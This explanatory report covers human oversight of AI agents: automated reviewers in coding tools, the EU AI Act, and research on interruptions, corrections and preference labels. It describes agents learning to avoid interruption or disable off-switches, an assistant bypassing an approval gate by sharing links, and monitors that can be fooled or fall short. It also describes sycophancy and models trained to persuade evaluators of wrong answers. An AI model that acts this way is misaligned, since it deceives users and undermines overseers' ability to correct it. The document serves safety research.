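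Unattended work also makes it harder for a person to intervene in real time. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who has started 2,425 Claude Code sessions since December, more than he could have watched. Some of them were for jobs that run on their own, such as compiling daily notes.

Driverless cars illustrate the staffing needed to keep people on call. In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo reported that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, though not every car is on the road at once. The cars provided over 400,000 rides a week, so each ride took no more than about 106 seconds of staff time, including time spent waiting for requests. Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three cars, according to Human Progress, but have since relaxed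 the rule.

Waymo needs so few people because they don't watch the cars continuously. According to Particle.news' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*, they give advice only when a car requests it, and the car can reject the advice. The ratio therefore shows how many cars one person can help, but not how many one person could monitor for mistakes the cars don't detect. The user of a software agent that asks for approval can miss mistakes in the same way, since the user sees only the actions that trigger a request.

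Companies also limit how far remote staff can take over. A signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a Waymo car and a centre in the United States, and 250 milliseconds for centres abroad. At 30 miles an hour, a car moves four to seven metres during the signal's round trip, before the person has had time to think. This delay matters much more for steering than for advice. Some Waymo staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at two miles an hour, but Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that this had not happened outside training. Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, said in a letter published by Senator Markey's office that its specialists could give advice but not drive remotely. According to techyes, Tesla allows remote driving at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort, for example to move a badly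 placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer is an approval gate where a model decides instead of a person. It can decide before the action runs, so it meets the timing condition without anyone having to watch. In the OpenAI snapshot, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and asked the user in the other three, so the user faced three prompts instead of 720.

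Claude Code's harness first applies the user's own rules about which actions to allow, forbid or ask about. Among the actions those rules don't settle, it allows most file reads and most edits inside the project folder. The rest go to a reviewer model, which may differ from the model doing the work.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the review as having two stages. The model first decides quickly, without reasoning, whether to block the action, and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it blocks, it considers the same information again and reasons step by step before making a final decision. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. Most actions need only the quick check, so the second stage adds little delay overall, but it lets through some dangerous actions that the quick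 check blocked.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ on what the reviewer can see and how much say the user has after a refusal. *Auto-review* describes OpenAI's version.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer checks | Actions that earlier rules have not settled | Actions that need approval, mainly to leave the sandbox |
| What it sees | The user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most tool calls | The user's and agent's messages, relevant tool calls and their results |
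| After repeated blocks | The user approves or refuses actions again | The agent's turn ends after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews |
| If the user disagrees with a block | The user can retry the action with manual approval | The user can approve one retry, but the reviewer can refuse it again |

Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the reviewer so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It also hides tool results, because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. As a result, the reviewer sometimes lacks facts it needs. For example, an agent may try to delete a folder whose name came from the output of an earlier command. The reviewer cannot see that output, so it blocks the deletion until the agent writes out the full path or the user names it.

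One incident inside Anthropic closely resembles the salary email. A user told an agent to cancel "my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked through the list of jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The reviewer should block such an action because the user never named that job and it could belong to someone else.

An agent that starts helper agents needs additional checks. Its instructions look like a user's to the helper, so a task the user never requested can appear authorised. Claude Code's reviewer therefore checks the task before the helper starts, each action while the helper works and the full history when it finishes.

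Users can also set limits in conversation. If someone tells Claude Code not to publish changes until they have checked them, the reviewer blocks attempts to publish until the user lifts the restriction. But the reviewer reads the restriction from the conversation each time, so the limit can disappear when the software shortens a long session to save space. Anthropic's documentation recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

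After repeated blocks, Claude Code returns to manual approval, and automated review resumes once the user approves an action. In an unattended run, with nobody to ask, Claude Code skips the blocked action and the agent continues with other work. Anthropic's original design ended the run instead. Both designs prevent the dangerous action, but an agent that continues may produce work that depends on a step it never completed.

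An automated reviewer interrupts the user less often but makes each remaining decision harder. Someone who approves every action knows roughly what the agent has been doing, while someone who gets three requests in 10,000 actions has probably been working on something else and has to catch up before answering. The reviewer also passes on only the actions it flags as risky, so the user never sees the ones it wrongly allows. In late 2026, Anthropic nevertheless extended automated review from most subscription plans to all plans, as the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code.

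### The legal duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many systems for hiring, credit scoring and policing. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust its output too readily, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to intervene, or to stop the system safely with a button or similar procedure. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

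The law requires human oversight that fits the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, but it does not require a person to approve every action. It is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In most cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An automated reviewer can support this oversight but cannot replace it, because Article 14 requires that human beings be able to oversee the system.

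A programming or browser agent does not legally count as high-risk merely because it acts on its own, but it could if an employer used it to screen job applicants. Beyond legal requirements, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list interruptibility and human oversight as two of ten principles for managing risks from agents, in a companion to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research. It makes sense to list them separately, because the ability to stop an agent helps only if someone knows when to use it.

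The EU planned to apply most high-risk duties from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Article 14 will apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

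## What theory says about the value of each

Preference labels and live interventions both give information about what people want, even when someone clicks Stop only to end one run. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, interpret both as choices from a set of options and assume that people are more likely to pick a better option than a worse one. The information we get from feedback then depends on what else the person could have picked.

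### What a choice reveals

Jeon and colleagues write the probability that a person picks option c from a set C as

$$P(c \mid C) = \frac{e^{k\,r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{k\,r(c')}}$$

Here r(c) is the value of the behaviour that the option leads to, and k measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At k = 0 the choice is random, and at high k the person almost always picks the best option. With two options and k = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula that developers use to train reward models.

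| Feedback | Options | What the choice suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Preference label | The two outputs on the screen | The chosen output is better than the other one |
| Correction | Every change the person could have made | This change is better than the other possible changes |
| Stop | Halting now, or letting the run continue | Halting now is better than what the system was about to do |

A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information. If the office manager replaces Bergman's address with Berg's, her correction can carry up to nine bits, because she chose one contact out of 500. If she clicks Stop instead, the developer learns only that stopping was better than continuing. She may have stopped because the address was wrong, because the file was wrong, or because she wanted to reread the message. Jeon and colleagues add that a person's choice of feedback type is also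 informative. Someone who stops a robot when they could have corrected it probably thought a small correction would not be enough.

Even a detailed correction gives no information about what all the options have in common. In one of Jeon and colleagues' examples, a robot crosses a room with a rug in it, and a person compares two routes that both end at the goal. The comparison shows that the person wants the robot to avoid the rug, but not that they want it to reach the goal. In the researchers' simulations, demonstrations of the whole task were the most useful feedback early on, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning.

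The developer often has to guess what options the person had, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to wrong conclusions. For example, their model treats leaving a system alone as a choice to let it continue, but a person makes that choice only if they are watching and able to stop it.

Suppose 10% of the assistant's emails contain a mistake, and that the manager, when she is watching, stops 90% of the bad ones and none of the good ones. If she watches an email and lets it go out, the chance that it contains a mistake falls from 10% to about 1%. If she looks at the screen only a fifth of the time, the chance falls only to about 8%. If she is away, it stays at 10%. A developer who treats every uninterrupted run as approved will train on many mistakes that nobody saw.

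### How errors compound

Developers also train models to copy each step of an expert's demonstration of a task. Experts rarely get into the situations that a model's mistakes lead to, so after one mistake the model may face a situation unlike anything in the demonstrations, which makes another mistake more likely.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, compare how fast a learner's mistakes can accumulate with and without an expert's corrections. Without corrections, the expected number of mistakes grows in the worst case in proportion to T²ε, where T is the number of steps in the task and ε is the learner's error rate in situations from the demonstrations.

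For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, T²ε is 100. This upper limit is useless here, because the task can't contain more than 100 mistakes. Ross and colleagues also cite an exact formula for a problem in which each prediction builds on the one before. It gives about 29 mistakes, whereas a 1% error rate over 100 steps would suggest one.

Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations and then attempts the task. For every situation the learner gets into, the expert records what they would have done. The developer adds these answers to the dataset, trains the learner on all of it, and repeats. The learner therefore gets examples of how to continue after its own mistakes.

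With this method, the extra penalty grows in proportion to uTε, where u is the most that one mistake can add to the penalty for the rest of the task. If u is 1, the learner in the example makes about one mistake in 100 steps. If each mistake takes ten steps to repair, the extra penalty is 10. If a mistake ruins the whole task, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than T²ε. The comparison makes DAgger look slightly better than it is, because ε now means the error rate in the learner's own situations, where 1% is harder to achieve.

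The email to Bergman is a mistake of the last kind, so a correction helps that run only if it comes before the assistant sends the email.

DAgger does not require live intervention, because the expert can go through the learner's steps later. But a takeover produces similar data, because the person starts from wherever the system has got to. The training data then includes recoveries from mistakes, which a flawless demonstration lacks.

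### How much corrections add to demonstrations

Later work has narrowed the gap between demonstrations and corrections. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the amount by which a learner trained on fixed demonstrations falls short of the expert can also grow only in proportion to T. The learner must train with the logarithmic loss, which is standard for language models, use the same weights at every step, and be able to copy the expert exactly. The expert must always act the same way in the same situation. Under these conditions, letting the learner consult the expert does no better in general without further assumptions.

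In experiments by Foster and colleagues with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner did not fall further behind the expert as tasks got longer. The quadratic growth can return if the expert's actions vary, as most people's do. They still expect corrections to help in practice, and say the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to show why.

Foster and colleagues count complete runs, whereas Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count the individual steps that an expert labels. This changes the result, because an expert who corrects a learner need not go through all 100 steps of a run. Li and Zhang's method asks about one randomly chosen step, updates the learner and starts another run. Its guarantee is better than the one for demonstrations if

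$$\text{cost of a correction} \ll \frac{R}{\mu} \times \text{cost of a demonstrated step}$$

where R is the highest possible score for the task and μ is the most that a single mistake can cost. If the whole task is worth 100 points and a mistake costs at most five, corrections have the advantage as long as each costs far less than 20 demonstrated steps. If one mistake can cost all 100 points, the advantage disappears. On several simulated robot tasks, the method matched or beat demonstrations with half as many labelled steps, although it gained less on the easier ones.

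Some evidence suggests that language-model agents have the problem DAgger addresses. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) reports that agents drift further from the situations in their training data as a run goes on. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter programming agent. It solved 22.9% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, after training on fixed demonstrations, and 27.3% after training with a version of DAgger. The expert was a larger model that could answer at every step, which few people could do for thousands of runs.

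### Coverage in preference data

The results on compounding error are about demonstrations. They don't carry over directly to preference labels, because a label doesn't show what to do next. The corresponding result for preference data is about coverage, or how well the labelled outputs represent everything the trained model might produce.

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) measure coverage as the ratio of an output's probability under a new policy to its probability under the starting model, which they assume produced the labelled outputs. They prove that DPO needs global coverage, which means this ratio stays below a fixed limit for every policy that training might produce. RLHF needs only local coverage, where the limit applies to policies close to the starting model.

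The difference comes from the penalty that keeps a model close to where it started. Suppose the starting model asks which Anna the user means half the time and guesses half the time. Once in 100,000 attempts, it sends the salary file to the entire address book. Labellers compare asking with guessing and never see the third response. DPO then can't distinguish between these two trained models:

| | Asks | Guesses | Sends to everyone | KL penalty (before multiplying by β) |
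|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 10% | Almost never | 0.37 |
| Model B | 9% | 1% | 90% | About 10 |

Both models ask nine times as often as they guess, and the DPO loss depends only on that ratio, so the loss is the same for both. RLHF calculates its penalty from outputs the model generates during training, so the penalty would immediately reflect model B's tendency to write to everyone.

This is a worst case. A real model uses the same weights for every response, so training on one pair also changes others, often for the better. Song and colleagues show that DPO can find good responses that are missing from its data. They propose keeping the fixed labels and adding fresh, unlabelled outputs to calculate the penalty. This method beat ordinary DPO at summarising posts and on general chat benchmarks without extra human judgements.

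Training on fresh outputs doesn't require anyone to watch the system while it runs. The reasons to intervene live are therefore to prevent harm in the current run and to gain the information that a well-chosen correction adds.

### When interruptions distort what a system learns

A system trained on interventions may learn to avoid the person who intervenes. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this with a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting a box indoors and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and brings it inside to keep it dry, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes therefore earns only 0.5 points per attempt on average, which gives the robot an unintended reason to stay indoors.

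Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. Whether it does depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate Q(s, a), the long-run reward of taking action a in situation s. After each step, they move the estimate towards these targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'_{\text{next}})$$

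Here r is the reward just received, s′ the new situation, and γ a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning uses the best action available in the new situation, whereas Sarsa uses the action the agent takes next.

When the robot steps outside, the best action is to carry a box, which is worth 1 point. Q-learning uses that value even if a person then shuts the robot down, so the robot keeps going out. Sarsa includes the forced shutdowns and estimates the value at about 0.5, so the robot stays in. Orseau and Armstrong prove that a small change repairs Sarsa. After an interruption, the changed algorithm uses the action the robot would have chosen instead of the one the person imposed.

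Their proof requires the robot to try every action often enough to learn its value, so a person can't interrupt it every time from the start. The reward must also be correct to begin with. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly without estimating Q, could be repaired as easily. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use for reinforcement learning on language models, among those that are not safely interruptible without modification.

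Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to any case where a supervisor changes an agent's action. Some algorithms ignored the changes, while others learned, to varying degrees, to avoid changes that lowered their reward. According to a summary of these results in the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), evolutionary strategies were among the worst in this respect. They keep whatever variations score best, which can include ones that disable the off-switch.

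An office assistant could develop the same fault. Suppose a developer rewards it for every task it finishes and gives it nothing when a user refuses to approve an email. It can earn more reward by sending the right file to the right person, or by sharing the file through a link if the approval gate doesn't cover links. Training will favour whichever is easier to learn.

Orseau and Armstrong want the system to learn nothing from an interruption, while Jeon and colleagues want it to learn as much as possible. The difference comes from their assumptions. In Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse example, the reward is already right and the person interrupts because of the weather. Jeon and colleagues assume that the reward is unknown and that the person intervened because the system was doing something they didn't want. In a real product, people may intervene for either kind of reason. If the manager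 stops the email because the address is wrong, the developer should train on that, but not if she stops it because she has to leave. A log that records only the stop looks the same in both cases, which is a good reason to ask users why they intervened.

### A high risk of failure is not enough

A person who supervises many agents can't examine every step and needs some signal of when to step in. The obvious signal is a high risk of failure. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, argue that this is the wrong quantity to use. What matters is how much better the result will be if someone intervenes:

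$$\tau = Q_{\text{intervene}} - Q_{\text{continue}}$$

Each Q is the expected value of the outcome, minus the costs. The risk of failure affects only the second term.

Suppose two runs each have an 80% chance of failing if the agent continues. Success is worth 1 point, failure −1 and quitting 0, and handing over to an expert subtracts 0.05. Continuing is therefore worth −0.6 in both runs. In the first, the expert would succeed 90% of the time, so a handover is worth 0.75. In the second, the agent has already broken something the expert can't repair, so a handover raises the chance of success only from 20% to 22%. The handover is then worth −0.61, and quitting is the best choice. A supervisor who knows only that the risk of failure is 80% can't tell whether to hand over or quit.

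Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks that an agent carries out through text. They replayed each run to the same point several times, each time either continuing, handing over to an expert program, or quitting. When the estimated risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was the best choice in 46% of cases and quitting was the best in 48%.

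Zhang and colleagues then trained two controllers to decide when to intervene. Both used the same 26 features, type of model and kind of decision rule, but one learned to predict failure and the other the value of a handover. They scored the controllers by regret, the average shortfall compared with the best available choice. Regret was 0.51 for the controller that predicted failure and 0.09 for the one that predicted the value of a handover. When they corrected a confidence score to give more accurate probabilities, its average error fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but its regret did not change.

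In another test, on 300 new tasks, the expert was GPT-5.4, a stronger language model. A controller that relied on the risk of failure handed 48% of the tasks to the expert, and 37% of all tasks succeeded. A controller trained on the results of interventions handed over 35%, and 45% of all tasks succeeded. When the expert received every task, 40% succeeded.

The gains depended on an expert that could rescue a run. In tests on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, where the only intervention was to have the same model check its answer, regret fell by at most 0.03. No people took part in any of these tests. A human expert would be slower and more expensive than GPT-5.4, which would lower the value of a handover.

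An intervention can also spoil a run that was going well. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) counts both effects by running each task with and without interventions. In one set of runs with Qwen-3-8B, a small language model, interventions rescued seven tasks that would otherwise have failed and ruined 11 that would have succeeded. If p is the share of tasks that fail without help, r the share of those that interventions rescue, and d the share of successful tasks that they ruin, interventions help overall only if

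$$p\,r > (1 - p)\,d$$

When an agent fails often, a supervisor has many failing runs to rescue and few successful ones to disrupt. For a model called GLM, the study put the break-even failure rate at 74%. GLM failed 85% of the time without help, and interventions had positive or neutral effects. A reliable agent needs a more careful supervisor, because most of the runs the supervisor could disrupt are going well.

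### A model of a tiring reviewer

So far, the person who reviews an action has been equally reliable every time. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled what happens if reliability falls as requests for approval accumulate. After ℓ reviews, the chance that the reviewer recognises a dangerous action is

$$\text{reliability}(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - K)\big)$$

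where K is the number of reviews the person can do before getting tired. With K = 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review, reaches 20% at the 65th, and stays there.

Turan applied this formula to 125 actions a programming agent might propose, 83 of which he had labelled as needing approval or a block. A language model gave each action a risk score. Actions that scored above a cutoff went to the simulated reviewer, and the rest ran automatically. Turan varied the cutoff to find the share of actions a person should review.

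| Reviews before fatigue begins (K) | Best share to review | Dangerous actions that get through at the best share | Dangerous actions that get through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, reviewing every action is worse than reviewing only some. Reviewing harmless actions uses up the reviewer's attention, so the reviewer is tired when dangerous ones arrive.

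But Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it. He says the result follows directly from that assumption and describes a plausible model, not real people. The formula also leaves out rest, so a reviewer who takes a coffee break after 40 approvals is as tired afterwards as before. On the other hand, it assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, which is generous. A company can't use the figures to work out how many approvals its staff can handle.

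The benefit of fewer reviews also depends on the risk score, because skipping reviews helps only if most of the skipped actions are harmless. In Turan's formula, even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, so cutting reviews at random would let more dangerous actions through.

Choosing which actions to leave out is difficult when people disagree about what is risky. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in the roles of three reviewers. It labelled 87 of them safe as the pragmatic reviewer, but only 45 as the cautious one.

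### Working out the break-even point

The value of stepping in can be put in money. Let c be the cost of reviewing one action, p the chance that the action is harmful, q the catch rate, and H the harm in dollars. For preference labelling, let L be the total cost of collecting labels and training on them, N the number of actions that the improved model will take, and p′ its new error rate. Live review and labelling pay for themselves if, respectively,

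$$c < p\,q\,H \qquad\qquad \frac{L}{N} < (p - p')\,H$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 in every 10,000 of a model's actions are harmful and a reviewer blocks half of the harmful ones. Each review takes 10 seconds, which costs 10 cents if the reviewer earns $36 an hour. A labelling project costs $500,000 and lowers the rate of harmful actions to 8 in 10,000, and the model will take 100 million actions.

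| | Harm of $100 | Harm of $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of reviewing an action | $0.05 | $5 |
| Cost of reviewing an action | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Value of labelling, per action | $0.02 | $2 |
| Cost of labelling, per action | $0.005 | $0.005 |

Labelling breaks even at a harm of $25, and reviewing every action breaks even at $200. For a harm of $100, labelling is therefore worth four times what it costs, but review loses money. For a harm of $10,000, both are clearly worthwhile.

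The number of uses matters as much as the harm. If the model takes only one million actions, labelling costs 50 cents per action and breaks even when the harm is $2,500. A developer with millions of users can therefore afford to train away small annoyances, but a company that builds an agent for its own accounts department may do better to review the large payments.

Each method reduces the value of the other. After the labelling project, reviewing a $10,000 action is worth $4 instead of $5, because fewer actions are harmful. If reviewers are already in place, labelling is worth $1 per action instead of $2, because the reviewers would have blocked half of the errors it prevents. In this example, doing both still makes sense.

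Reviewing only the riskier actions can make review worth its cost even when the harms are small. Suppose an automated reviewer passes 1% of actions to a person, including half of the harmful ones. One in 20 of the actions the person sees will then be harmful. At the same catch rate, each review still costs 10 cents but is worth $2.50, even if the harm is only $100.

The catch rate is the least reliable number in the calculation. It is zero if harm happens before the person can react, and it may fall as reviews accumulate. If reviewers blocked only 13.6% of harmful actions, as in the Anthropic experiment, the break-even harm for reviewing every action would rise from $200 to about $735. If a reviewer also mistakenly refuses one good action in 100, and each refusal wastes $2 of someone's time, the cost of a review rises from 10 cents to 12.

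The inequalities also assume that whoever pays for the review bears the harm, but most of the harm from the salary email falls on other employees. If the manager counts only $100 of a $10,000 harm as her own, reading each request costs her more than it saves her, and she will approve without reading. Her employer has to answer to those employees, so it has a reason to require the check for payroll files.

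## Experiments on training from labels and from interventions

The break-even calculation uses an assumed figure for how much training improves a system. Researchers have measured this improvement in games, robots and language models, and it depends heavily on when people gave feedback and what they could see at the time.

### Two experiments from 2017

Christiano and colleagues tested whether people could teach an agent a task just by comparing clips. In eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, they hid the score from the agent and used a model trained on people's choices to reward it. Each experiment with human feedback took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

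On the robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons came close to training on the true score. Human labels were usually slightly less useful than labels that a program calculated from the score. On one task they were more useful, because the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

The games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Enduro, a driving game, training on human labels worked better than ordinary training on the game's score. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, but the labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

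The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their time. The main attraction of preference labels is that a person can recognise a good backflip without being able to do one or write a formula for it.

However, the researchers had to collect labels throughout training. In a test with simulated labels, they collected all of them at the start, when the agent was still a beginner. In Pong, some of the resulting agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the same rally going endlessly.

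In experiments by Saunders and colleagues, agents learned to play from the game's score while one of the researchers blocked moves that would cause a catastrophe. The agents also received a penalty for each blocked move. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate that person's decisions. The Blocker supervised the agents for another 12 to 24 hours with the game at full speed, much as an automated reviewer does today.

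| Game | What the researchers defined as a catastrophe | Catastrophes with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 1 per 10,000 frames, down from 50 |

Without supervision, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

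The Blocker failed only in Road Runner, where the agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the easy first level. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker's training data contained too few similar examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in their 20,000 labelled frames. Retraining the Blocker on the corrected frames cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

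Agents trained with penalties but no blocking learned to avoid most catastrophes but never stopped causing them. In Pong, the agent apparently forgot how bad the forbidden zone was after staying away for a while, and had to enter it again to relearn. Even after mastering the game, it attempted a forbidden move about once in 100 episodes, so the Blocker had to stay on.

Saunders and colleagues also worked out how much human time the method needs:

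$$\text{human time} = \text{time per observation} \times \text{observations per catastrophe} \times \text{catastrophes needed}$$

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples, which comes to about four and a half hours of watching. A trained agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 100,000 observations, and at that rate 120 examples would take 110 days. A person watching an agent therefore collects fewer examples per hour as the agent improves.

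### When labellers reward the wrong answer

A label can also be wrong, and the model will still learn from it. The best-studied case is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them when they are mistaken. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five AI assistants tested, on four kinds of writing task. In existing preference data, labellers were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Both people and the reward models trained on their choices sometimes ranked a convincing sycophantic answer above a correct one.

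Agreeing with users is often appropriate, though, because they are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement. Using three datasets of human preferences, they had a language model grade how strongly each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In a check on 299 examples, the model matched the majority of human graders 92% of the time on whether agreement was inappropriate.

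| Dataset | Who labelled | Winner agreed more | Tie | Winner agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers hired by Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries, recruited to study differing values | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When ties are excluded, the more agreeable response won 59% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was justified. For valid factual claims, for example, the more agreeable response beat the less agreeable one by over 14 percentage points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

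The datasets differed most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. In those cases, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in favour in HH-RLHF, and 2.3 against in Community Alignment. Visitors voting for a favourite answer may be judging something different from people recruited to think about values. Developers can therefore reduce sycophancy before training by choosing labellers and instructions carefully.

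Even a weak preference for agreement can change a model a great deal. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived an exact formula for the change, assuming that training reaches the best policy for its objective:

$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(M_{\text{agree}} - M_{\text{correct}})}{Z}$$

Here p is how often the starting model agrees with a false claim. M_agree is the average of e^(r/β) over its agreeing responses, M_correct is the same average over its other responses, and Z is the average over all its responses. As before, r is the reward model's score and β is the strength of the penalty.

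Suppose the starting model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and 55% of labellers prefer the agreeing answer. The reward model then scores agreement 0.2 points higher. Training raises the rate of agreement to 23% with β = 1, but to 65% with β = 0.1. A starting model that agreed only 1% of the time would be much less vulnerable, reaching 7% with β = 0.1.

The formula averages an exponential, so a few responses with very high scores can outweigh many ordinary ones. Training can therefore increase sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average, as long as a few flattering answers score extremely well. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, reward models often favoured agreement, and this changed the trained model's behaviour in every configuration they tried. Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for agreement just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above the starting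 model's rate. To apply this penalty, a developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement with false claims.

Sycophancy can also come from sources other than human labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small Llama model with an AI judge whose scoring instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. They deliberately chose values likely to favour agreement. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points. Adding a user's profile just before the question raised it by seven points on average across 14 models, without any training. A developer who sees sycophancy in a product, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update, therefore can't assume that the labellers caused it.

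### Evaluators who became easier to mislead

Labellers who check an answer carefully can still misjudge it, and training can make this more likely. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) trained models to answer questions and write programs, then had people judge the results. Training with an imperfect reward led people to approve more of the models' answers, including more of the wrong ones.

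To find the cause, the researchers repeated the training with a perfect reward based on the true answers. The models gave more correct answers, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. Mistaken approvals increased much less than with the imperfect reward. On the question-answering task, the explanations were generally unconvincing because the reward had not improved them, and many evaluators chose "unsure". On the programming task, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better. Training with the imperfect reward had taught the models to persuade people even when the answers were wrong.

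This could weaken live intervention too. The office manager at an approval gate sees what the assistant shows her, and an assistant trained to win approval may describe a doubtful email in reassuring terms. Showing her the actual recipient and attachment makes it harder for the assistant to mislead her.

### Feedback after the consequences

Labellers usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. *RLHS* (2025) tested showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they give feedback. In the salary example, a labeller would see the assistant's report that it had sent the file and a puzzled reply from Bergman at the supplier.

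The researchers tested the method in simulations and with human participants, on three tasks in which an AI gives a person advice. Models trained on feedback given in hindsight were significantly more useful to the people they advised than models trained on immediate feedback, and user satisfaction stayed high. The evidence supports delaying the judgement until the labeller can see whether the advice worked.

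A simulated outcome helps only if it resembles what would really happen, and the researchers expect longer chains of cause and effect to need more elaborate simulations. Using real outcomes would avoid that problem, but the feedback would take longer to arrive.

### Turning a takeover into preference pairs

A takeover contains a comparison, because the person rejects the system's action and picks another in the same situation. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, use this to get several preference pairs from one correction. Their method, tested mainly on a simulated car, works as follows:

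1. The agent proposes an action, and the software predicts where the car will be over the next ten steps, or about one second, if it keeps doing the same thing.
2. A person sees the predicted path on the screen. If it leads to a crash or off the road, the person takes over with a gamepad for those ten steps.
3. The software goes through the first four predicted positions and records for each one that the person's action is better than the agent's.
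4. Training makes the person's action more probable than the rejected one in those positions. It also teaches the agent to copy what the person did while driving.

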